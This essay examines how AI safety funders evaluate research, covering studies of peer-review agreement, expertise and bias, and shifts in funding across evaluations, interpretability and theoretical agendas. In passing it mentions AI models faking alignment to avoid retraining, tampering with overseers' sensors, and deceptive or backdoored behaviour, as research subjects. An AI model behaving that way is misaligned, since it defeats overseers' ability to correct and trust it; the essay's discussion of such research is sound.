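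The specialists rated Collins's answers just below those of their own colleagues and well above those of physicists from neighbouring fields, who averaged 2.4 per answer, not far above "unconvincing". The best-scoring of these physicists had learned about the subject from seminars, popular articles and papers they read for peer review and policy committees. A busy grantmaker learns about a field in much the same way. Barish had also learned about LIGO this way, as a member of its oversight committee, and in 1994 he still couldn't tell whether the project was sound.

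On this evidence, years of immersion helped Collins more than a nearby technical background helped the astronomers. That counts against the Physics World reviewer's expectation that a physicist from another field would outdo a fluent sociologist. But the test was very small, and the table gives group averages without showing how much individuals varied. Collins also had his reputation at stake, while the astronomers were doing him a favour.

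Funders read answers more often than they write them, so the markers are a better comparison. The two social scientists with no special knowledge gave everyone roughly the same score. Of the two physicists from another university, one gave the specialists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, while the other's marks were close to random. One of these physicists was a particle physicist, like Barish and Sanders before they joined LIGO. Good scientific training evidently does not guarantee that someone can recognise a right answer in a neighbouring science.

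Even a high score would not show that someone could choose what to fund. Most of the questions had answers that specialists accepted, which Collins could learn by talking to them. A funder has to decide what a field should do next, and specialists often disagree about that. Collins's fluency helped him follow the argument between Spero and Barish about noise, but it wasn't enough for him to know who would turn out to be right.

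### How expertise goes out of date

Collins gave the specialists lower marks than their colleagues did, and he looked into why. One question was about the noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins thought the main reason for building there was to avoid the effect of wind, which changes the density of the air and so alters the pull of gravity on the mirrors. He marked the physicists down for not saying so. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found this effect to be small and had come to worry more about tiny ripples in the ground.

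This mistake is a problem for grantmakers who used to do research, because someone with outdated knowledge may take a correct proposal for an ignorant one. AI safety also changes quickly. Open Philanthropy named four research directions in its 2021 request for proposals and 21 areas in its 2025 request. Staff who learned the field in 2021 and have since worked mainly on budgets could easily be in Collins's position now.

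Collins thought he could repair such gaps with a few emails or a short conversation. It bothered him more that he no longer knew the people. When the first signal arrived in September 2015, he saved messages from 45 physicists and roughly knew only 20 of them, whereas a few years before he would have known about 40. Without knowing the person, he often could not tell how seriously to take a remark.

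Collins illustrates what he had lost with a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, who claimed a link between bursts of gamma rays and gravitational waves he believed he had detected years earlier. To an outsider, it looks like work that might win a Nobel Prize. When Collins asked physicists about it, he found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so far that his colleagues ignored the paper. A funder who read only the paper would have been impressed, though any specialist could have quickly told them that nobody believed it. But the specialist would have been judging Weber rather than the paper, and the same habit could lead specialists to dismiss a good idea from someone with a bad reputation.

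### Reviewers who are close to the work

Insiders may know more, but they may also favour their own kind of research. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li tried to measure both effects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score applications for medical research. She linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so she could compare applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them.

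A simplified equation shows how she could separate knowledge from favouritism:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × (quality × closeness)

If having close reviewers with influence helps an applicant whether the work is good or bad, that is bias. If funding follows quality more closely when those reviewers are present, they know something the others don't. Li measured quality by later publications and citations. She could do this for rejected applicants too, because much of their preliminary work still appeared in journals.

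Li found that reviewers favoured their own area but were also better at telling good projects from bad ones within it. On balance, "the benefits of expertise weakly dominate the costs of bias", so a funder that insists on impartial reviewers may choose worse projects.

This gives some support to Open Philanthropy's refusal to rule out every adviser with ties to an applicant. It gives less support to what happened in 2017, when two advisers worked for OpenAI, because citing someone's paper is a much milder tie than working for them. NIH committees also include many scientists who can argue with a biased colleague. Li could only count papers and citations, whereas the main worry about AI safety research is that a whole line of well-cited work might be irrelevant to safety.

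An experiment at a medical school seems to have produced the opposite result. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 evaluators. Each evaluator scored 15 proposals without knowing who had written them. They gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel proposals.

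The two findings can both be true. Li's reviewers knew the applicants' names and could help an approach they believed in. The medical school's evaluators saw only the text, and a specialist can find more flaws in a text. That experiment measured scores, not later results, so it can't show whether the specialists were too harsh or the others too lenient.

A funder should be careful about comparing scores from different reviewers. Suppose a specialist in backdoors reviews a machine learning team's proposal, while a general AI researcher reviews a mathematician's because no specialist is free. The team may get the lower score only because its reviewer noticed more problems. Sending both proposals to the same two people would help, though each reviewer would then be judging at least one proposal outside their own field.

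The penalty for novelty is worse for a young field. Few people specialize in an unusual idea, and other people have little to compare it with. MIRI predicted in 2016 that outsiders would be unimpressed by its papers whether or not it had made progress, and reviewers in medicine seem to have the same problem judging unusual work.

### When reviewers disagree

Two experts on online learning disagreed about one of MIRI's papers. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) suggests that such disagreement is normal. In the study, 43 experienced reviewers scored 25 real applications for cancer research, following NIH's usual procedure. Before discussion, two scores for the same application were no more alike, on average, than scores for two different applications, so an applicant's result depended more on the reviewer than on the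 proposal.

All 25 proposals had eventually won NIH funding, some after revision, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. They might have agreed much more about weak ones. Funders with many applicants face a similar task once they have removed the clearly weak proposals, and near the cutoff they may be choosing almost at random while feeling sure of their reasons.

Discussion is the usual remedy, but it can bias scores downward. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects, then saw other people's scores and could change their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing a worse one than to raise it after seeing a better one. It made no measurable difference whether the other scores came from people in a similar field or a distant one.

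Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 8 and 4 out of 10. After comparing scores, the enthusiast drops to 6 and the critic rises only to 5, so the average falls from 6 to 5.5. If they shared only their scores, the drop doesn't reflect any newly found flaw. It would hurt a divisive project most at a fund that averages scores, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. The S-process protects such a project only if the enthusiast doesn't lower their score during the discussion.

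A funder can also let one person overrule the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2017), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. Outside experts score its proposals, but program directors, who are also technical specialists, can choose projects with lower average scores. The directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially those that at least one reviewer rated very highly. The agency therefore funded more uncertain and creative ideas than it would have by following the averages.

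Open Philanthropy made the same kind of choice in 2017, when one enthusiastic reviewer persuaded it to raise MIRI's grant. ARPA-E's directors were better placed to make such choices because they could usually follow the reviewers' technical arguments and judge the merits of the enthusiast's case. Goldstein and Kearney show which projects the directors picked and that their choices suited the agency's mission, but not that the extra risk produced better technology.

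### AI safety researchers comparing proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton applied the same kind of test to AI safety research in *TASTE* (August 2026). To find out whether AI models could judge this research, they first had to measure how well people judge it.

The study started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. One was what research would help when a defence against malicious instructions keeps scoring well on tests even though new attacks still get through. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in total.

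Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

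Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50 per cent. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels was 49 per cent. It rose to 68 per cent only among preferences that researchers then held with strong confidence, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which the researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal in 77 per cent of these pairs. That figure covers only easy cases, but a grantmaker also has to decide when two proposals seem close or when their confidence is weak. In those cases, the ten researchers agreed about as often as they would have by guessing.

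Some of the disagreement came from haste. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, which is 10 minutes each, as a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also worked out. From recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues sorted the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave | 23% |
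| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More time would prevent most of the misreading and confusion, and specialists would already know the earlier work. Neither would do much about the two largest causes of disagreement. One is that reviewers differ on whether a technique will keep working on more capable systems, which nobody can check yet. The other is that they give different weight to novelty or importance, which is partly a matter of priorities. In the scheme of Collins and colleagues, the funder is entitled to set those priorities, so it could remove some of this disagreement by telling reviewers what it cares about.

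The researchers sometimes rated proposals outside their own specialty, and Baig and colleagues recommend matching raters to narrower areas in future. Even so, if professional safety researchers barely agreed before filtering, a grantmaker without their experience has little reason to feel sure after a quick read.

The researchers in the test also had only the science to judge, because a model had written every proposal. Funders usually consider the applicant's record, honesty and past failures too, and this knowledge may make their decisions better than these figures suggest. It might also make them agree more without being any more accurate, because everyone has heard the same things about the same applicants.

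### What agreement leaves out

Each label in the test records which proposal one confident researcher scored higher. A score of 1 meant the proposal was about as good as typical language model output, and a 5 meant it could have come from a full-time safety researcher. These scores measure how well a proposal matches professional standards. Nobody carried out the research, so nobody knows which project in each pair would have taught the field more or made any AI system safer.

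Experts can also agree on something false. If Collins had answered his question about underground detectors in 2000, specialists would probably have given his explanation about wind and air full marks, because it matched what the field believed. Physicists later had an instrument and a decade of measurements to correct that belief. Alignment researchers may have neither for questions about systems that don't exist yet.

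Baig and colleagues tested AI models against the same labels. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time. The rest were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs of proposals, each score could be off by about 10 points. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers accepted that the fair comparison was with pairs of people who had talked, since the models had no discussion. On this evidence, a funder cannot yet leave such choices to a model, although when a model disagrees with the labels, the labels may be wrong.

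### Whether funders can learn from results

People who make many similar decisions can improve if they find out which ones went wrong. In 2025 the leader of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that AI safety funders have almost no chance to do this. He had an interest in the matter, because Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned his group down.

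A review of the staff at five funders found almost nobody who had awarded grants at an ordinary foundation. That inexperience need not matter if grantmakers can learn on the job. A funder of malaria programmes can look at malaria rates to see which grants worked, then work out which ways of choosing grants were best. But a policy paper about AI may have its effect decades later or never, and the most important outcome is whether a catastrophe happens. By the time a funder knows that, it is too late to choose differently. Citations and praise from colleagues arrive sooner but are weak evidence of whether the paper reduced any risk.

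He concluded that funders should at least write down what they are looking for. For five years he had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where independent judges awarded points under published criteria. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Everyone could see the final scores. The AI safety funders sent his group rejections without scores. Open Philanthropy had published criteria for governance grants, but it weighed them as a whole.

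A grantmaker objected that applicants would chase points, perhaps by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The scoring system's proposer suggested scoring the quality of the meetings too. He also wanted funders to be free to overrule the total if they explained why.

His argument is about governance grants, and the part about feedback applies less to technical ones. The machine learning team will find out within a year or so whether its detector catches backdoored models, and other researchers can repeat the experiment. A grantmaker who keeps backing methods that fail will notice. But the experiment cannot show whether catching planted deception helps against deception that arises by itself. Technical funders can therefore learn who does competent work much faster than they can learn which agendas matter. The risk is that a grantmaker with a good record of judging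 competence may come to trust their judgment of whole agendas just as much.

They could learn more from the short-term results than they seem to at present. A grantmaker could write down, before each grant, the chance that the project will meet a stated goal. The Brier score measures how good such a forecast was:

score = (forecast − result)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Someone who predicts an 80 per cent chance of success scores 0.04 if the project succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Saying 50 per cent always scores 0.25, so a grantmaker who averages above 0.25 over many grants would have scored better by saying 50 per cent every time. Longview already attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. Published scores for those predictions would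 be better evidence of judgment than a biography.

Published eligibility rules, like those in Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical request, save everyone time, but written criteria don't ensure that reviewers agree. NIH's reviewers work from written criteria, and the ten researchers in the TASTE study had a detailed scoring guide, yet the members of each group didn't agree much with one another. Awarding points for "likely to reduce the risk from deceptive AI" would mostly turn a grantmaker's opinion into a number, whereas points work for housing because a judge can count apartments.

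The case for criteria is stronger on grounds of fairness. An applicant who is told that a funder rejected the theory behind a project, rather than sent a polite form letter, can answer the objection, look for a funder with a different view, or stop. Scoring each criterion separately would also help the funder notice when it had turned down strong research because the work didn't fit its priorities.

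A funder that wants to check its own judgment also has to look at the projects it rejected. If it follows only its grantees and most of them do well, it can't tell whether it chose well or nearly all the applicants were good. Li could separate these possibilities at NIH because rejected scientists kept publishing. In AI safety, a project that one funder rejects sometimes gets money from another. Coefficient Giving could list the technical projects that it declined and others funded, wait two years, and ask researchers who don't know which projects it funded to compare them with its own grants. This would cost little compared with the grants.

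Published evaluations of past grants are scarce. In *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021), an independent researcher, tried to assess how the fund's early grants had turned out, but could not find enough information about some of them. Funders' own accounts mostly describe single cases or general regrets, such as Cotra's view that Open Philanthropy had relied for too long on whether it liked the researcher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund regularly compares its Speculators' early grants with its panel's later choices, but these are two sets of opinions, and both could be wrong about the same project.

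## Which research agendas gained and lost funding

Funders could decide which research agendas survive even though they may be unable to tell which ones matter. This section compares four kinds of work: agent foundations outside MIRI, other theoretical alignment research, interpretability, and evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Funding for evaluations rose sharply. Interpretability also grew fast, though AI companies did much of the work themselves. Agent foundations shrank, and the record for other theoretical research is mixed. Funders' technical judgments explain only part of these changes.

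### What the grant records show

Nobody publishes a reliable account of how much funding each agenda receives. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* was meant to help funders see this, but reports that it "proves to be hard".

In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), Thomas Barnes took Open Philanthropy's list of grants on AI risk, removed those for policy and sorted the rest by subject, usually from the grant's name alone. When he wrote, he counted $28 million for 2024, of which 68 per cent, or about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks. Grants for everything else had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and he projected $10.8 million for 2024.

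That would be a fall of 83 per cent in two years, but the real fall was probably smaller. Barnes included training programmes and forecasting, whereas Cotra put Open Philanthropy's technical research grants at only about $25 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy also adds some grants to its public list late, and it later reported $46 million in technical grants for 2024. Yearly totals also don't show when multi-year grants are spent. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley a five-year grant of about $11 million, so CHAI still had money to spend while the recorded totals were falling.

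*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) covers more funders. Its dataset lists 79 grants and government budgets from 2005 to mid-2026, worth $764 million in total, and sorts most of them by research direction. The dataset leaves out many grants, since Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mentions more than 320 from that funder alone by 2025.

The dataset's figure for interpretability, $1.04 million, is far too low. Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, a team led by Atticus Geiger received $737,000. Open Philanthropy also gave Northeastern University $562,128 for David Bau's research, and Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs* records a $230,000 grant to the start-up. These four grants alone total $4.1 million. The dataset's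 compiler calculated that interpretability drew 37 times as much research attention as its funding would predict. Using $4.1 million instead would reduce that multiple to about nine.

The sums below are therefore minimums. They come from these sources and from the November 2026 edition of the *ai safety funder bulletin*.

| Kind of work | Sums on record | Main funders |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations outside MIRI | No reliable total; $207,000 in grants and prizes for corrigibility research in 2026 | Small specialist funds and individual donors |
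| Other theoretical work | CHAI: $5.6 million in 2016 and $11 million in 2021; Cornell: $1.5 million in 2022; Safeguarded AI: a budget of $74 million | Open Philanthropy, FTX, the British government |
| Interpretability | At least $4.1 million in grants; $50 million of venture capital for the company Goodfire | Open Philanthropy, AI companies, investors |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | About $19 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024; about $95 million from others, nearly all in 2024 and 2025 | Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the governments of Canada, Australia and the US, the EU |

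The boundaries between agendas are debatable. Corrigibility counts here as agent foundations because MIRI developed the idea, and CHAI counts as theory although it also runs experiments. The evaluations figure includes the entire budgets of government institutes, some spread over several years, but leaves out the £100 million that Britain announced for its AI taskforce in 2023, which the dataset's compiler classed as field-building. The taskforce became an institute that tests AI models, and counting its £100 million under evaluations would more than double the dataset's total for that category.

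The figures for 2026 could change the ranking. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. It expects to commit at least $1 billion in 2026, more than all the funding in the *Genealogy* dataset. Coefficient Giving's public database omits some of its largest grants, including the $160 million for Resolution.

### Evaluations grew once there was something to test

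Funders sped up a change that researchers had begun, since the first specialist teams formed before most of the money arrived. Beth Barnes started the group that became METR in 2022, and Apollo Research followed in 2023. That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave them $325,000 and $882,000 respectively, and the British and American governments set up safety institutes. Open Philanthropy's large grants came in 2024, mostly through Cotra's request for tests of AI agents.

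The success of deep learning explains much of the timing. Tests of dangerous abilities had little to measure until language models could write working software or help with laboratory biology. Berger and Oehlsen also argue for funding such tests on technical grounds, because AI companies cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have built it. Governments had their own reasons to support testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and only testing can show whether a model has crossed one.

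Funding for agendas other than evaluations fell, and the staff shortage that Favaloro described explains this better than a change in Open Philanthropy's view of the science. Cotra was running the technical grants almost alone, and she put most of her effort into evaluations. Once the new team under Favaloro invited proposals in 21 areas, technical grants more than tripled. If Open Philanthropy had concluded that the other agendas were poor, hiring more people would not have revived them so quickly.

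Barnes worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived but wouldn't stop anyone from building them. The Seoul promises partly address this, but they are voluntary. A grantmaker who can judge whether a test is well designed may be no better than anyone else at predicting what a company will do when its model fails it.

### Companies paid for much of interpretability

Interpretability research also began to grow before philanthropists invited proposals for it. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues published *Circuits*, which traced how small groups of units inside an image-recognition network work together. Open Philanthropy made interpretability one of the four directions in its 2021 request for proposals. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counted 34 interpretability papers by keyword in 2020, 125 in 2023 and 657 in 2025.

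AI companies had the models and computers that interpretability research needed, and could pay the salaries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published major interpretability projects in 2024, and DeepMind released its tools publicly. Grants to universities and non-profits are therefore a poor measure of the total effort. A philanthropist might also give less to a popular agenda because companies were already paying for much of it.

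Technical advisers may have helped interpretability gain funding. Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, was one of the four technical advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI, so Open Philanthropy already trusted him. Open Philanthropy made the Leap Labs grant mainly because an outside technical adviser recommended it. DeepMind's enthusiasm for interpretability is better evidence that the advisers were right than Anthropic's, which is not independent because Olah and Dario Amodei, another of the four, helped found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's staff had also liked research on making AI reasoning visible since 2015, well before the boom.

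Researchers have since changed their minds about the goals of interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes a "pragmatic" approach that applies simple tools to specific problems, such as detecting hidden goals, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. Schmidt Sciences then offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. The call closed in May 2026.

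Redwood Research is the clearest case of a funder backing a team before the team had settled on its agenda. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022. Redwood did not set out its programme on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, until 2023. The *Genealogy* dataset counts the earlier grants as funding for control, although Redwood was then working partly on interpretability. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed more than $70 million to Redwood over two years.

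### Why agent foundations shrank

Two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI almost $20 million in 2021, so it did not give up agent foundations for lack of money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists MIRI's agent foundations work as ten full-time jobs that ended in 2024. The whole technical field had 620 full-time jobs in 2025.

Outside MIRI, money was much scarcer. The Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round in 2026. ILIAD, which grew out of a conference on alignment theory, funds foundational research but does not publish the size of its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund had been a natural place for independent researchers to apply. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025.

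The fund's managers said they closed it partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Such friction would make it harder to fund a theorist without an employer, even if every funder admired the theory.

Technical judgment did count against this work, both in the 2016 review of MIRI and in the high bar Open Philanthropy set for entirely new approaches in 2025. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is just as sceptical of Paul Christiano's later attempts at mathematical proofs. It argues that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", so progress on alignment probably will be too. That inference is reasonable given how people have made AI more capable, but it is weaker if safety requires a guarantee about situations nobody can test.

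Funders still supported some theory. Besides Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI, FTX's Future Fund awarded $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory. ARIA, a British government research agency, budgeted $74 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. Some theorists were also turning towards the systems that companies build. ILIAD, for example, once invited theoretical research on ReLU networks, a standard kind of neural network. Funders seem to have turned against theory that ignores deep learning more than against theory in general.

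### When the donor decides

In June 2024 Good Ventures put its own preferences ahead of the advice of its grantmakers at Open Philanthropy and said it would stop funding several areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of any one field. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and was "not reflective of the value of their work".

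Alexander Berger discussed the decision in a forum post, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). Good Ventures would not fund some subjects his staff had wanted to explore, including whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Moskovitz gave his reasons in the replies. Each new area took his attention and caused him stress, as well as costing money, and he felt responsible for what grantees did. He had first tried to deal with individual cases, but could not connect his impressions at the time of a grant with how it later turned out. He also said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough. He decided to give up whole areas, even though he expected some of that work to be valuable.

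Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy for its AI safety work, and he thought this amounted to blacklisting a community and its methods. He argued that unusual questions about digital minds, decision theory and the distant future had drawn talented people and other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn, into the field. Moskovitz doubted that those donors would otherwise have stayed away. He accepted that he had needed to make broad exclusions, and that his decisions had discouraged people at Open Philanthropy in ways he had not intended.

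A fundraising answer in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* gives what it calls a speculative estimate that the research group Rethink Priorities had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and, case by case, some research on humanity's long-term strategy.

The withdrawal cut less than a tenth of the field, so it can explain only a small part of the fall of more than 80 per cent that Barnes found. But a donor's preferences can also have effects that no database records, because a grantmaker who expects the donor to dislike an idea may never investigate it. Berger warned that staff would need a stronger case for any grant that would take up Good Ventures' limited time.

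In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment theorist John Wentworth, having already paid him a smaller early grant. It said it found some of his public statements objectionable, which is a judgment about him rather than his theory.

Berger himself called the field's reliance on one funder "a structural risk". Habryka said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from building ways for other donors to give, and Moskovitz accepted a lot of responsibility for the lost time. When a sceptic asked how a programme that depended on Open Philanthropy could make funding more diverse, Habryka replied that he had wanted money only to build and run the system, while other donors supplied the grants.

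Two years later Moskovitz was using such systems himself. He provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and Tallinn provided the rest. This lets a different set of judges influence how Moskovitz's money is spent, but it also makes another of the field's main funders partly dependent on him.

### What happens when funders share advice

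Having several funders protects a good agenda only if they do not all make the same mistake. Suppose three funders consider an agenda that deserves support, and each has a 70 per cent chance of recognising it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97

If all three funders follow the same adviser, who is also right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one accepts a good agenda is only 0.7. If the agenda is bad, each funder has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly accepting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, if they judge independently, and 0.3 if they share an adviser.

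| | Independent judgments | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A good agenda gets at least one funder | 97% | 70% |
| A bad agenda gets at least one funder | 66% | 30% |
| Average number of funders for a good agenda | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Average number of funders for a bad agenda | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On average, money is split between good and bad agendas in the same way whether funders judge independently or share an adviser. If three funders give $1 million each, a good agenda receives an average of $2.1 million in both cases, but with a shared adviser it receives either $3 million or nothing. Independence is therefore most valuable when the first million matters more than the third, as it often does for a new idea that needs a small team to find out whether it works. Independence is less attractive if bad projects use up scarce researchers or help companies build more dangerous systems.

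The model also assumes that the adviser is no better than the funders. An adviser who accepted 90 per cent of good agendas and only 10 per cent of bad ones would be worth sharing. The model treats each agenda separately, but an adviser who undervalues theory will tend to reject every theoretical agenda, so none will be funded that could show the adviser was wrong. Finally, the model gives the funders equal budgets. When one funder plans to spend over $1 billion and the others far less, a small funder can keep a few people working but cannot replace the money that the largest funder refuses to give.

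Real funders fall between the two cases. Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, sits on the advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. So does JueYan Zhang, who runs a separate AI safety fund. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares have judged applications for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Funders with members in common may still make different decisions, because these people disagree about a good deal and the S-process lets one enthusiast support a project that others dislike.

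A long list of funders can look like stronger evidence than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal funders for 2025 and calls their support "a strong vote of confidence". The five include Open Philanthropy, under its new name, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI may well deserve the money, but an outsider should not count five independent judgments without knowing who advised each funder and where its money came from.

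### The argument that funders reward easy problems

Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field could go wrong even if nobody gave bad advice. He compared alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he dropped them in the park.

In Wentworth's example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its overseers cannot check. She sees how hard it is, makes no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He gets some small results, feels encouraged and wins more funding. Wentworth thinks Bob has not helped with any problem that is likely to decide whether AI goes well, but a funder who sees Bob's results cannot tell whether they matter.

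A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Funders support 100 researchers, 50 on easy problems and 50 on hard ones. Each year, 80 per cent of those on easy problems and 10 per cent of those on hard ones have results, and funders renew grants only for researchers with results, regardless of how important their problems are. After one year, 40 remain on easy problems and 5 on hard ones. After two years, 32 remain on easy problems and an average of 0.5 on hard ones.

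Wentworth adds two other causes. People avoid a problem when they cannot see where to start, and a company racing to build powerful AI will prefer a theory of safety that lets it continue.

The funding record partly supports Wentworth's view. Funding grew fastest for evaluations, which produce clear results in months. People who survey the field also see finished work most easily. Arb Research, which compiled the 2025 review with funding from Coefficient Giving, admitted that the review mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". A funder who uses such a survey to find neglected subjects will miss some of the most neglected. One exception to the pattern is that Open Philanthropy increased its grants to MIRI after an unfavourable review.

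Later reviewers of Wentworth's essay defended choosing problems on which people can make progress, since a problem ten times as important is still the worse choice if progress on it is 20 times less likely. One reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS trainees. Another found much of the essay insightful but thought people with good research taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

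The best argument for empirical work is that researchers can learn from experiments that they are wrong, while a theorist who misunderstands how recent AI systems learn may not find out for years. Berger and Oehlsen point out that researchers can now use these systems to study dangers they had long predicted, such as models that pretend to accept their training so that it will not change them.

Wentworth's strongest answer is that if an AI system can tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, a dangerous failure may look exactly like success, and researchers cannot learn from it by trial and error. Experiments on weaker systems help only if those systems fail in similar ways while people can still detect the failures. Neither side can yet show how often that will be true.

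Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, because he has seen physicists find ways to approach the hard problems. He also thinks they should form a community mostly separate from the current one. He does not compare the physicists' results with those of other researchers, and Collins's test with the gravitational-wave questions showed that skill in physics does not guarantee good judgment in a neighbouring field. His proposal for a separate community is stronger, because it might produce reviewers whose mistakes differ from those of current reviewers.

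### Criticism from outside the field

Academic critics think shared assumptions go well beyond the choice between theory and experiment. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people in AI safety form and spread their beliefs by looking at online forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and hold together a community with shared moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge.

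By one account, a student might read about existential risk in a university group, follow the forums, take career advice from the same community and join an AI company. FTX's Future Fund strengthened this community by funding its organisations, research and media. Coefficient Giving now supports many stages of this path, and some of its technical grantmakers used to run training programmes for AI safety researchers. A person can therefore learn which problems matter from people the funder supports, then become a grantmaker and judge applications by the same standard.

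This is a good reason to look for reviewers from elsewhere, but it does not show that the community's technical claims are false. Ahmed and colleagues also stress what its members share more than what divides them. Wentworth and the people he criticises disagree about whether most of the field's research is useful at all. Open Philanthropy says it deliberately funded people who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies. Berger and Oehlsen mention two groups it supported that published conflicting findings on whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Open Philanthropy also gave the top prize in its essay contest on AI risk to a paper that strongly challenged its own views.

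Those examples show that Open Philanthropy is willing to fund disagreement among people who accept catastrophic risk from AI as the subject. They are a weaker answer to critics who would start with the harms AI already causes. Open Philanthropy can reply that donors are entitled to choose their priorities. The critics worry that so much money can make one donor's priorities look like scientific conclusions.

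Some of this criticism applies more to companies than to philanthropists. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* introduces a collection of academic papers whose editors say that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science journals will print. Philanthropic money can help by paying for research that companies would prefer not to see, but only if the donors' fortunes do not depend on those companies. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in for charitable purposes, and donate the shares to a malaria charity.

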